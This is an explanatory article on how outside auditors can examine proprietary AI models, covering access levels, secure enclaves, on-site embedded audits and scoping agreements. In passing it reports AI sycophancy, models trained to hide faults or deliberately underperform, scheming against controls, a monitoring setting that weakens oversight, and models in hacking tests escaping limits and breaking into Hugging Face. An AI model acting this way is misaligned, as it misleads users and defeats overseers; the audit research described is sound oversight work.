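# Auditing proprietary AI systems from the inside: secure on-site access, non-disclosure agreements and conflict-of-interest rules

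## What auditors need to see and why developers hold it back

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of its developer (the company that built it), against stated criteria, which may come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own safety policy. It gives regulators, customers and the public something better to rely on than the developer's word. The leading language models, which underlie chatbots and AI agents, are hard to audit well because most are proprietary, meaning that the developer sells the use of the model but keeps its workings secret. An outside auditor can question the system as any customer can, but can learn how it arrives at its answers, and how the developer made it, only if the developer agrees to show more.

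Auditing from the inside is one way to get that agreement. The auditor works at the developer's premises, on equipment the developer controls, and signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that limits how the auditor may use and share what it learns. Conflict-of-interest rules restrict the auditor's financial and personal ties to the developer and its rivals. How many of these safeguards an audit needs depends on what the auditor has to see.

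### Levels of access

A language model consists largely of its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. As the model processes a prompt, it computes temporary numbers called activations, which are the closest thing to a record of how it handles that prompt. A gradient measures how much a small change in a weight or an input would change some result, such as the probability of a given answer. Training uses gradients to improve the model, and an auditor can use them to search for inputs that make it fail. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved at one point in its training.

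*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies the kinds of access an auditor might have, partly using terms from software testing. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it gives users empty praise or drops a correct answer because the user prefers a wrong one. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, to the point of fuelling users' anger and urging impulsive actions.

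An auditor with **black-box access** can only send inputs and see outputs. The natural test for sycophancy is to ask each factual question twice, once plainly and once with a remark that the user believes some wrong answer, and to count how often the reply changes. Such testing does catch sycophancy. Techzine (2025) reported that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, through a programming interface with relaxed filters, Anthropic's Claude models were regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed delusions.

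**Grey-box access** adds limited internal information, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. The auditor might then find that a user's remark lowers the probability of the correct answer from 95 to 55 percent, a shift that would not be visible in the reply. Probabilities also give steadier estimates from fewer samples, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access. The term "grey-box access" alone therefore does not make clear what an auditor could do.

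**White-box access** means access to the full system: weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows what this can add. The researchers took three small open models and picked out questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly once the user had stated a wrong opinion. They then copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, to find where the right answer came back. In a 32-layer Llama model, the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, but the model settled on an answer only from layer 17. The researchers traced the opinion to a small set of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Switching off a few of these heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement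 and barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models, the signal was spread over more heads. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", a different set of heads made the model change its answer.

An auditor with such results knows something about the cause of the fault and can look for it in conversations that no tester has thought of. But a result for one kind of sycophancy in one model can't be assumed to hold for other kinds or other models. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) showed that flattery, sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement could be increased or reduced separately inside several models, so ruling out one kind of sycophancy does not rule out others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions had closely related internal patterns in a Gemma model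 but much less related ones in a Llama model, so the auditor would have to repeat the work for each system.

**De facto white-box access** lets the auditor run all these analyses indirectly, including the whole experiment on attention heads. In the scheme of Casper and colleagues, the auditor loses only the ability to copy the weights.

**Outside-the-box access** covers information about how the developer built the system and how people use it, including code, documents, training data and internal test results. The GPT-4o episode shows why an auditor might want it. OpenAI's tests before release had missed the flattery. Some testers had said the model seemed slightly "off", but favourable trials with users persuaded the company to go ahead, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from DeepLearning.AI. The update had also added a reward signal (a score that training pushes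 the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the main reward signal, according to an OpenAI post quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. An auditor who could only query the model could have found the flattery but would have had to guess the cause. The training records and testers' notes contained that information, and checkpoints from before and after the change would have let the auditor confirm it.

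### What a clean result is worth

The argument that auditors need to do more than query a model and read its outputs goes back to the 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues. Such black-box testing reveals a fault only if the auditor tries an input that triggers it. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and no finite number of queries can guarantee that a fault is absent unless the auditor makes further assumptions. For example, a thousand replies without flattery don't prove that a model never flatters, because the auditor may have asked the wrong questions. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers helps little, because the explanations language models give tend not to match how they reached those answers.

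Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier trained on the model's internal representations could not predict whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any collection of harmless chats. This seems right, but few capable models would pass the test. A model that has read the user's statement will usually represent it somewhere, whether or not it goes on to pander, so in most audits the classifier would succeed without showing whether the model panders. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyze large models thoroughly.

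The deeper access they argued for had also hardly been tried. The outside audits of leading proprietary systems that they surveyed, up to January 2024, had involved black-box access and limited documentation such as model cards, which are developers' summaries of their models. Their evidence for deeper access came from research on models whose workings were open. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most evaluators still had only the access of ordinary users in December 2025, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access on a closed model. The embedded assessments of 2026, in which auditors worked among a developer's staff, came after both papers.

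Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue for black-box audits. They compare them to crash tests, which show how a car behaves in a collision regardless of its blueprints. Training data and methods cannot show how a model behaves, because the same data and method can produce models that behave quite differently. A black-box test also works on any system that takes the same kind of input, so auditors can standardise it, use it to compare developers and keep using it when a developer changes the design. It needs less technical skill and exposes no code or data. Cen and Alur conclude that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit but is not always enough, since it reveals nothing about a developer's intentions or the care it took.

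Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a statistical test, which helps to locate their disagreement with Casper and colleagues. Suppose the requirement is that the model gives up a correct answer to please the user in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The auditor draws 3,000 conversations at random from ordinary use and finds no such case. If the true rate were one in a thousand, the chance of finding none would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or just under 5 percent. The auditor therefore has grounds for saying that the fault is rare, provided that the sample resembles real use. Casper and colleagues rule out guarantees without further assumptions of this sort, so the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The access an auditor needs depends largely on what the audit is meant to establish. Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access under New York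 City's law on hiring software, which requires selection rates by sex and race. A random sample is much weaker evidence about the worst case, such as a single phrase that makes the model flatter the user.

A developer's incentive to share information also depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the auditor must prove that a system breaks the rules, the developer does best by handing over as little as possible, but a developer that must prove compliance has a reason to share more.

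Black-box tests show real behaviour only if the tested system is the one that customers get. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that instructions, filters and the routing of requests between models can all change behaviour while the underlying checkpoint stays the same. An auditor who sees only outputs may not notice the difference.

The best recent test of black-box and white-box tools favours the black-box ones, with some caveats. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden faults and to avoid admitting it, then had an AI agent try to identify each fault. The agent reliably found planted flattery through ordinary chat. It identified deference to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in 41 of 64 when it also had transcripts from a tool that stages longer conversations. Across all faults, it succeeded in 35.5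 percent of runs with chat alone and 58 percent with the best black-box tool. White-box tools helped with some models, hurt with others and never matched the best black-box ones. The faults were artificial, most results came from a single base model, and the agent often failed to use what a tool had found, so a skilled human with white-box access might do better.

These figures mainly measure how well auditors can find faults. They also support Casper and colleagues' doubts about whether a clean result means anything, and give reason to apply those doubts more broadly than Casper and colleagues intended. Every model in the experiment had a planted fault, and even with the best tool the agent failed to name it in 42 percent of runs. White-box access did not solve this problem. Its advantage may lie in finding faults that a model conceals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment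 in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### What the developer stands to lose

Developers commonly object that deeper access could lead to leaks. Several different losses hide in that word, and they call for different protection.

The most obvious risk is theft of the weights. A thief who has them can run the model without the filters and monitoring that surround the public version, which may harm the public as well as the developer. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights would do little harm, but that sharing certain products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the parameters without stealing the whole file. Charnock and colleagues warn that even the probabilities that come with grey-box access can reveal a model's size and design.

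Developers also hold back written trade secrets, such as training methods, data recipes, internal tools and the thresholds at which safety filters step in. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial system. Records of how testers got past the safeguards are also sensitive, because an attacker could use them directly. The fear of theft has some basis, since at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

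Know-how is harder to protect. An auditor who spends weeks with a developer's engineers learns which approaches work and which fail, and may take that knowledge to the next client without copying any documents or meaning any harm. The risk is greater when the same few auditors serve several competing companies.

Finally, an audit can damage a developer's reputation or legal position. It may uncover poor performance, weak safeguards or careless risk management, which could expose the developer to liability. Showing auditors the material can itself be unlawful, because privacy law restricts access to some datasets and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. An audit can be honest while weights, documents and know-how stay secret, but it fails its purpose if the developer can also keep unwelcome findings secret. The wording of the contract is therefore important,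 since a single confidentiality clause can cover both the developer's secrets and the audit's findings.

### Technical, physical and legal safeguards

Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. The technical safeguards are interfaces that let auditors run analyses remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The physical safeguard is a secure research environment at the developer's premises, where auditors can have unrestricted white-box access, much as nuclear inspectors work at the plants they inspect. The legal safeguards follow those in financial auditing, which include confidentiality clauses and training, terms of engagement for each client, and rules against conflicts of interest. They believe these measures can reduce the risk of leaks to about the level developers already accept.

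Casper and colleagues' one doubt about the secure room is whether, without outside legal structures, a developer could hold auditors to the rules as firmly as it holds employees. Developers already bind their staff with NDAs and could offer auditors similar ones, but an employee who leaks information may also lose a salary, shares and a career at the company. An auditor has less to lose, and should, because an auditor who depended on the developer in the same way would not be independent. US law partly addresses this problem in finance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets requirements for auditors' independence, and the Securities and Exchange Commission acts against those who use clients' information for personal gain. Casper and colleagues think similar enforcement could make giving auditors access about as safe as giving it to employees. They add that employees may be more likely to spread know-how,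 because developers regularly recruit researchers from one another.

Developers are most doubtful that their know-how can be protected. An interface can keep the weights on the server and a guarded room can keep documents inside, but neither can stop an auditor from remembering what they saw. To keep the auditor from using or sharing it, the developer can rely only on the contract, the conflict-of-interest rules and any law that enforces them.

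## Choosing between on-site and remote access

An auditor can study the inside of a model remotely, by running the analysis on the developer's servers or on a rented machine that neither side can look into. But each remote method limits what the auditor can examine, and some audit questions concern the company more than the model.

### Research interfaces

A research interface gives auditors a form of de facto white-box access by letting them send instructions for an analysis, whereas ordinary customers can send only prompts. To repeat the experiment on sycophancy and attention heads, an auditor would submit both versions of a question and ask the server to copy activations between the two runs. The server would check that the request used only permitted operations, run it on the real model and return the probability of each answer.

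Commercial services already offer a limited form of remote access. Casper and colleagues pointed to OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, which let customers change a model's weights without receiving them. An interface for audits would have to allow far more, and Casper and colleagues said that how to design one that is comprehensive, flexible and secure was an unsolved problem.

The results an interface returns can reveal a model's weights. A neuron in a language model multiplies each incoming activation by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, and the interface reports both the incoming activations and the sum. For one word, the activations are 1 and 2 and the sum is 8. For another, they are 3 and 1 and the sum is 9. Only the weights 2 and 3 fit both cases, so the auditor can work them out without having seen them.

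The same algebra works for a whole layer. Let W be the layer's weights, X a table of incoming activations with one column per token (a word or part of a word), and Y the corresponding sums. Then Y = WX, and anyone who holds X and Y can calculate W = YX⁻¹, provided that X has as many independent columns as the layer has inputs. A layer with 10,000 inputs would need 10,000 columns, which a document of about 7,500 words might supply. If the interface returned each product of a weight and an activation separately, dividing a product by its activation would recover the weight. Rounding and near-duplicate activations make the calculation less exact in a real model, but an auditor who recorded activations throughout a model for legitimate reasons could still end up with a partial copy of it.

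A developer can reduce this risk by returning finished results instead of raw activations, or by capping how much data leaves. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a standard interface for internal signals and a controlled channel for releasing results, which limits how much anyone could extract. Such limits also restrict the audit, because researchers often find unexpected faults by browsing raw data. Developers and auditors will therefore disagree about particular requests. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which the developer can object to a request and someone then rules on the objection. This seems necessary, since a developer who could refuse any request by citing leakage would control the audit.

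Even with a well-designed interface, the developer can see every test the auditor runs, and the auditor has to trust that the server is running the same model that customers use.

### Flexible queries

With a flexible query, the auditor writes a test that the developer runs on the real model or dataset. The developer first gives the auditor complete access to a mock model and mock data, which have the same format as the real ones but contain no secrets. The auditor uses these to write and debug the code, and the developer then runs the finished code and sends back the results.

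Submitting code gives the auditor more freedom than a fixed menu of operations, and it works for data as well as models. To find out how often flattering replies appear in the training data, an auditor could write a search, test it on invented examples and receive only the count. Submitting code works less well for exploring a model's internals, because a mock model does not behave like the real one. Even the real models that Chen and colleagues studied differed in how they produced sycophantic agreement, so code written around a mock model could easily target the wrong part of the real one. Each correction would then require another round of submission and review.

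The developer can also read the auditor's code, including any test questions in it. Even an honest developer might accidentally include those questions in the training data for its next model, which would then do well on the test because it had already seen them. And the auditor has to take the developer's word that it ran the code unaltered on the real system.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave can hold a developer's model and an auditor's tests together while hiding each from the other party.

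The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip also signs a report containing hashes of the software it is running. These short codes are calculated from the software and would change if anyone altered it. Both parties compare the hashes with the ones they expect before they send anything into the enclave.

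A matching hash does not show that the software is harmless, since the expected program might send the auditor's questions out of the enclave. Each party therefore needs to read the code beforehand. But the developer's code for running the model is usually a trade secret, and the auditor may want to hide its grading method. Trask and colleagues address this by letting each party black out parts of its code. A tool then checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions, such as basic arithmetic, and that none of these functions can send data out of the enclave.

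An audit then runs as follows:

1. One party rents and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege.
2. Each party requests the signed report and checks it.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model and the tests.
4. The developer uploads the model and the auditor uploads the tests, each with the necessary code.
5. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
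6. The enclave runs the code and releases the results to whichever party the two have agreed on.

OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that develops privacy software, tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body then called the AI Safety Institute. In this small trial, GPT-2, an old model with public weights, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the participants, all on one call, needed 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test. Moving the files and computing the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. *Enabling External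 Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) calls the exercise a trial run, which is a fair description because neither organisation had put a real secret at risk.

Both sides did so in a larger trial that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on AI audits, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on one Nvidia H100 processor. Its questions came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither auditor saw the weights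 and Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the replies. AVERI graded the replies to its own questions and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the protection. The Gemini code relied on proprietary components that the engineers could not replace within the project, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the code or check it against the approved list. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its source code, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on the software. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude against them, and here the cloud provider was also the developer under test. The arrangement probably gave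 good protection against questions leaking into training data by accident, but it would protect less well against a developer determined to cheat.

The Gemini trial was also only a black-box test. It protected the auditors' secrets better than an ordinary API would have, but gave them no more access to the model.

Separate evidence suggests that white-box tools can run in an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe an experiment by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on a platform that their own company sells. The think tank used an open-source tool to record activations inside GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors. Encryption slowed the work by about a third, compared with 5 to 7 percent when a model only answers questions. The slowdown was larger mainly because the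 tool makes the main processor issue instructions one at a time, and each exchange with the graphics processors must be encrypted. This would be tolerable in most audits. But GLM-5.1 is an open model, so the experiment did not test whether a developer would entrust a secret model to the same set-up.

McCann-Sayles and Verma also say that auditors using an enclave can be sure they are testing the correct weights. The enclave can show that a particular file was loaded, but auditors still need independent evidence that customers are using the same file.

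Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck for enclaves, as the 2024 trial had already suggested. Computing cost is not the limiting factor at present. Model size may become a harder problem, because the largest models need many processors, and the timing of the traffic between them could reveal something about the model's design. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers now agree secure infrastructure can make deeper access possible, but that developers have not put in place all that is possible.

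An enclave runs only code that both parties have approved in advance, so it suits an auditor who already has a precise question but not one who needs to look around, ask staff about an odd result or watch how the developer uses its own models.

### The case for going on site

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that working at the developer's premises can both give auditors deeper access and improve the developer's security. Remote access usually requires a password or digital key that works over the internet, and anyone who steals it gets the auditor's access. Stolen credentials are among the most common ways into an organisation's systems, and a leaked key can remain valid for months. The danger grows with the depth of access, since an attacker who took over a white-box interface might be able to extract weights or remove safety controls.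 An auditor who works in a guarded room on the developer's own computer doesn't need credentials that work over the internet.

On-site auditors can also examine the systems that the developer uses. Leading developers now have AI agents write much of their code, and they use monitoring software to catch agents that misbehave. How well the software works depends on settings, permissions and working habits that change all the time. A developer could build a replica for remote auditors, but they would find it hard to check its accuracy, and the developer would have to keep updating it.

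The first audit of this kind took place in March 2026, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined part of Anthropic's agent monitoring from the inside. It found that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify agents' activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A replica of the system might not have included the setting.

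Being on site also makes it easier to follow up on unexpected findings. When METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they asked how the company had put together the data they were analysing, and requested a fuller set of transcripts after finding limitations in the first. Such requests can also be made by email, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, but sensitive material is easier to discuss in the building where it is kept. Being on site does not guarantee access, however. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, so in those respects they had less access than a remote auditor with a good interface.

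### What going on site costs

Auditors have to travel for on-site work, and few organisations are qualified to do it, so weeks spent at one developer leave less time for testing other models. The developer's staff have to vet the visitors, prepare computers and workspaces, and escort them where necessary. Charnock and colleagues note that much of this resembles onboarding a new employee and expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. This is plausible for a company with thousands of staff but less clearly so for a small developer.

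A more specific drawback of on-site access is that auditors may accidentally learn unrelated secrets. An interface returns what the auditor asked for, but an auditor in an office may overhear a conversation or see a screen unrelated to the audit. Staff may also say more over lunch than in a formal interview. Some of this could be information a safety auditor ought to hear, including worries staff have not raised with management, so a developer that tried to prevent all informal contact would make the audit worse.

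An on-site auditor also depends on the developer's equipment. If a computer is slow, lacks a tool or loses its connection to a system, only the developer can fix it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers log auditors' activity and compare it with the agreed scope. This would help protect the developer's secrets, but it would also let the developer follow the investigation as it happens. An auditor who wants to keep test questions secret is better protected when working through an enclave than at the developer's office.

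### Test environments outside the developer

Remote testing can cause problems even when no secrets leak. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two incidents in which its models acted outside the intended limits of tests run by other organisations. Both tests measured hacking ability, and testers often switch off some of a model's safeguards for such tests.

In the first case, Irregular, a security company, intended to run its tests without an internet connection. A misconfiguration left the environment online, and a model that had been told it was offline affected a real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular paused the tests and informed OpenAI on 29 July. In the second case, UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access to make the test realistic, but did not tell the models exactly what they could use it for. UK AISI identified 19 events that went beyond the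 test. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved a model from another company. UK AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after the test began, and contained it within about an hour. OpenAI heard about it on 3 August.

These incidents give developers a reason to care where outside testers run a powerful model. Once the model acts in someone else's environment, the developer relies on that organisation to isolate it, monitor it and report problems quickly. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of such tests, along with its expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and when to stop. On 1 October, UK AISI published an update on its own security changes.

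The account is a weaker argument for on-site audits than it may seem, though. In July 2026 OpenAI models also escaped the restrictions on a test that OpenAI itself was running, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The developer's own premises were evidently no safer in that case, and good isolation seems to matter more than where a test is run. The incidents also involved agents with hacking tasks and a route to the internet, so they are little evidence of the risks of asking a chatbot questions or measuring its activations through an interface.

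### Matching access to the question

Developers and auditors can combine these methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends, for example, that a developer show its most sensitive information on site to only part of the audit team, and that AI systems summarise material too sensitive to share directly. An auditor might run most tests remotely and visit only to examine live safeguards. Starting with the least intrusive method that can answer a question is usually sensible, provided that the auditor can ask for more access if the answer is inconclusive.

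Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each level of access allows. The table applies their list to particular audit questions and adds the setting in which an auditor could work.

| Audit question | Least intrusive access likely to answer it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model flatter users in ordinary conversations? | Black-box access over the internet, with a random sample of realistic conversations | Rare or deliberately triggered failures |
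| How does the model respond to test questions that the developer must not see? | Black-box testing in a secure enclave | Whether customers get the same model, and whether any uninspected code is safe |
| Does a user's opinion make the correct answer less probable, even if the reply stays the same? | Grey-box access to probabilities through an interface | The cause of the change |
| Which parts of the model produce the fault? | A research interface that returns finished results, or an enclave with white-box tools | Faults that only show up in raw activations the auditor cannot browse |
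| Can further training bring back a harmful ability? | Fine-tuning through a research interface | Whether someone with more time or better data would succeed |
| How common is a certain kind of material in the training data? | A flexible query that returns only counts | Whether the developer ran the search on all the data |
| Did a fault appear during training and disappear before release? | A research interface to earlier checkpoints | Why it disappeared, which may require training records |
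| Why did the developer release a model despite a warning? | Documents and interviews, remotely if the developer can safely share the records and otherwise on site | Discussions that nobody wrote down or mentions |
| Does internal monitoring catch misbehaving AI agents? | On-site access to the live systems and the staff who run them | Changes after the auditor leaves |

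## Agreeing the scope, depth and length of access

Even on site, an auditor depends on the developer for accounts, records and staff time, so the two sides have to agree beforehand on what the auditor will test, what evidence it can use and how long it can stay. Charnock and colleagues worked through these choices in September 2026, just after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to host outside auditors. Two months later, OpenAI signed agreements with four auditors. Within three weeks, it was arguing in public with one of them, Apollo Research, about how much of the training of OpenAI's models Apollo could examine.

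### Choosing the claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that audits start from specific claims. The developer states what it believes about its models' safety, and the auditor tries to verify or falsify those claims. If a contract requires only that the auditor "assess safety", neither side can tell which records the work requires or when it is finished.

Apollo, which specialises in testing whether AI models deceive their developers, is mainly concerned with scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows this to attempts by a model to subvert its own controls or those of its successors. A developer should be able to make four claims with confidence:

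1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the developer used it internally.
4. The developer would detect any reasoning that pointed towards subversion.

The claims differ in how much evidence they need. A single training task that rewarded subversion would refute the first claim, but to support it the auditor needs evidence from the whole of training, because behaviour can change along the way. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3, which found that the share of cases where the model remarked that it might be undergoing a test rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during one stage of training. A model may also learn to leave such remarks out of its written reasoning, in which case the released version shows no trace of them. Apollo Research's *Embedded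 Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues similarly that, in the break-in at Hugging Face, tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

The wording of a claim also affects what an auditor finds. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 percent of traffic. But according to Charnock and colleagues, its monitors for models' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests during which the models attacked Hugging Face. An auditor asked to check the 0.1 percent figure might well have confirmed it and stopped there, while one asked whether monitoring covered the riskiest activity would have had a reason to ask about hacking tests.

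Charnock and colleagues recommend that audits of a developer's internal use of AI cover at least three areas. First, the auditor should test whether monitoring catches misbehaving agents and whether somebody reviews the alerts in time to prevent harm. Second, it should test whether agents can get past the restrictions on what they can reach, since those restrictions have to hold when monitoring fails. Third, it should test whether models stay aligned with their developer's intentions throughout training and use, and whether the methods that keep them aligned will still work on more capable models. All three areas would be hard to cover in one visit. METR's first audit at Anthropic took three weeks and covered only part of the first area.

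### Systems, people and documents

Once the claims are clear, the two sides can work out what evidence each claim needs. Charnock and colleagues divide this evidence into infrastructure, personnel and documentation, and expect most audits to need all three.

Suppose a developer claims that staff review every serious alert about an AI agent within an hour. The auditor can check the alert logs to see how long past reviews took, plant an alert to test whether the system works today, and ask the reviewers what happens at weekends or which kinds of alert they have learned to ignore. An auditor with access to only one of these sources could easily get the wrong impression.

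Access to live systems lets the auditor follow an alert from start to finish, but it can also disrupt the developer's work. For example, an attack on a monitor may set off false alarms. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer tag the auditor's traffic so that staff can filter out the alerts it causes. The two sides would need to agree where the tag becomes visible, because a monitor with access to the tag might handle the auditor's attacks differently from real ones.

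The agreement also has to cover computing power, because permission to read a large volume of records is of little use if the auditor can't afford to process them. When METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they relied on AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, at a cost of roughly $400,000.

Conversations with staff let the auditor compare the official account with what people do, though staff may hold back or move sensitive discussions to places the auditor can't see. Internal messages are especially hard to handle because they are probably the best record of what employees thought at the time, but may also contain personal information and commercial plans unrelated to the audit. A developer could limit the auditor to particular channels or to searches on particular subjects.

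Documents are often the best place to begin, since the auditor can use incident reports and past test results to decide which systems to attack and whom to interview. They can also show that a developer's own tests were weak, for instance if staff tried only simple attacks on a monitor before concluding that it was robust. Preparing documents takes time, though, because lawyers and other staff may have to remove personal data and unrelated material. An auditor with a short visit should ask for them well before arriving.

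### Parity with the developer's own staff

A list of the systems and documents auditors can access soon goes out of date at a company that changes its tools every few weeks. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors have the same access as employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers where that comparison fits better. If the developer gives those employees a new tool, the auditors get it too, without a new negotiation.

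This is what people usually mean by "employee-like access", but the phrase doesn't specify which employee. A new engineer on an unrelated product may see very little of how a model was made, and even a senior researcher can't normally open every file in the company. A contract should therefore name the role. The standard also depends on the developer having a capable risk team. If its own staff can't see the training records they need, an auditor with the same access won't see them either.

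Auditors will still find during the work that they need something that wasn't agreed. Charnock and colleagues say that the developer should grant any such request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell the auditor. Putting the burden of justification on the developer is sensible because the auditor often can't explain exactly why it needs a record it has not seen. Knowing the reason for a refusal also lets the auditor propose a workaround. If the developer objects that a file contains customers' names, for example, the auditor can ask for a copy without them.

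A weaker arrangement leaves the decision to the developer but lets the auditor publish what it requested and received. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agreed to this for its pilot at OpenAI. The prospect of publication gives the developer some reason to grant more access, but publication itself comes too late to help the audit. Under either arrangement, the developer makes the final decision unless a third party can rule on a refusal.

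Deadlines for answering requests matter because a developer could comply with every request and still prevent the auditor from finishing by answering slowly. In a six-week audit, a request that takes two weeks to answer uses up a third of the time, even if the developer grants it.

### How long auditors stay

A **fixed audit** ends on an agreed date. Both sides can plan for it, which makes them more willing to take part, but they have to choose the date before the auditor understands the systems. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was planned for two days but took six. OpenAI agreed to further visits so that the investigators could address limitations in earlier versions of their report. If OpenAI had held them to the original plan, they would have had to publish with those limitations unresolved.

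A **flexible audit** ends when the auditor has met agreed criteria, such as completing a set of tests or answering each question with a stated degree of confidence. This leaves time to rerun a test that failed for technical reasons or to follow up an unexpected result. However, the two sides may disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. Charnock and colleagues suggest a maximum length, or a rule that both sides must agree to any extension. Requiring agreement would let a developer end an audit just as it became uncomfortable, so a generous maximum seems better.

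In a **continuous audit**, auditors stay indefinitely. Other industries have long done this. American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present, the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and federal examiners are permanently present at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Resident auditors learn the developer's systems once instead of at every visit. They can investigate an incident immediately and check months later that a fix still works. They may also grow too close to the people they audit, so Charnock et al. propose regular review by colleagues who work elsewhere.

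Charnock and colleagues think that the pace of AI development already justifies continuous audits. The argument is strongest for monitoring and permissions, where a finding can be out of date within weeks. It is weaker for questions about the past, because the records of a finished training run don't change. An auditor can find out in one long visit whether that run rewarded subversion. A permanent team also ties up scarce auditors. Where a permanent presence isn't feasible, Charnock and colleagues recommend regular visits of flexible length, with extra ones after important changes.

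### What brings them back

Unless the auditors stay permanently, the agreement has to specify when they return. The simplest option is to leave each visit to the developer's discretion, as Anthropic and METR did for their first audit. This is useful for trying out a new kind of audit, but in the long term it lets the developer invite auditors when it expects a good result and postpone visits when it does not.

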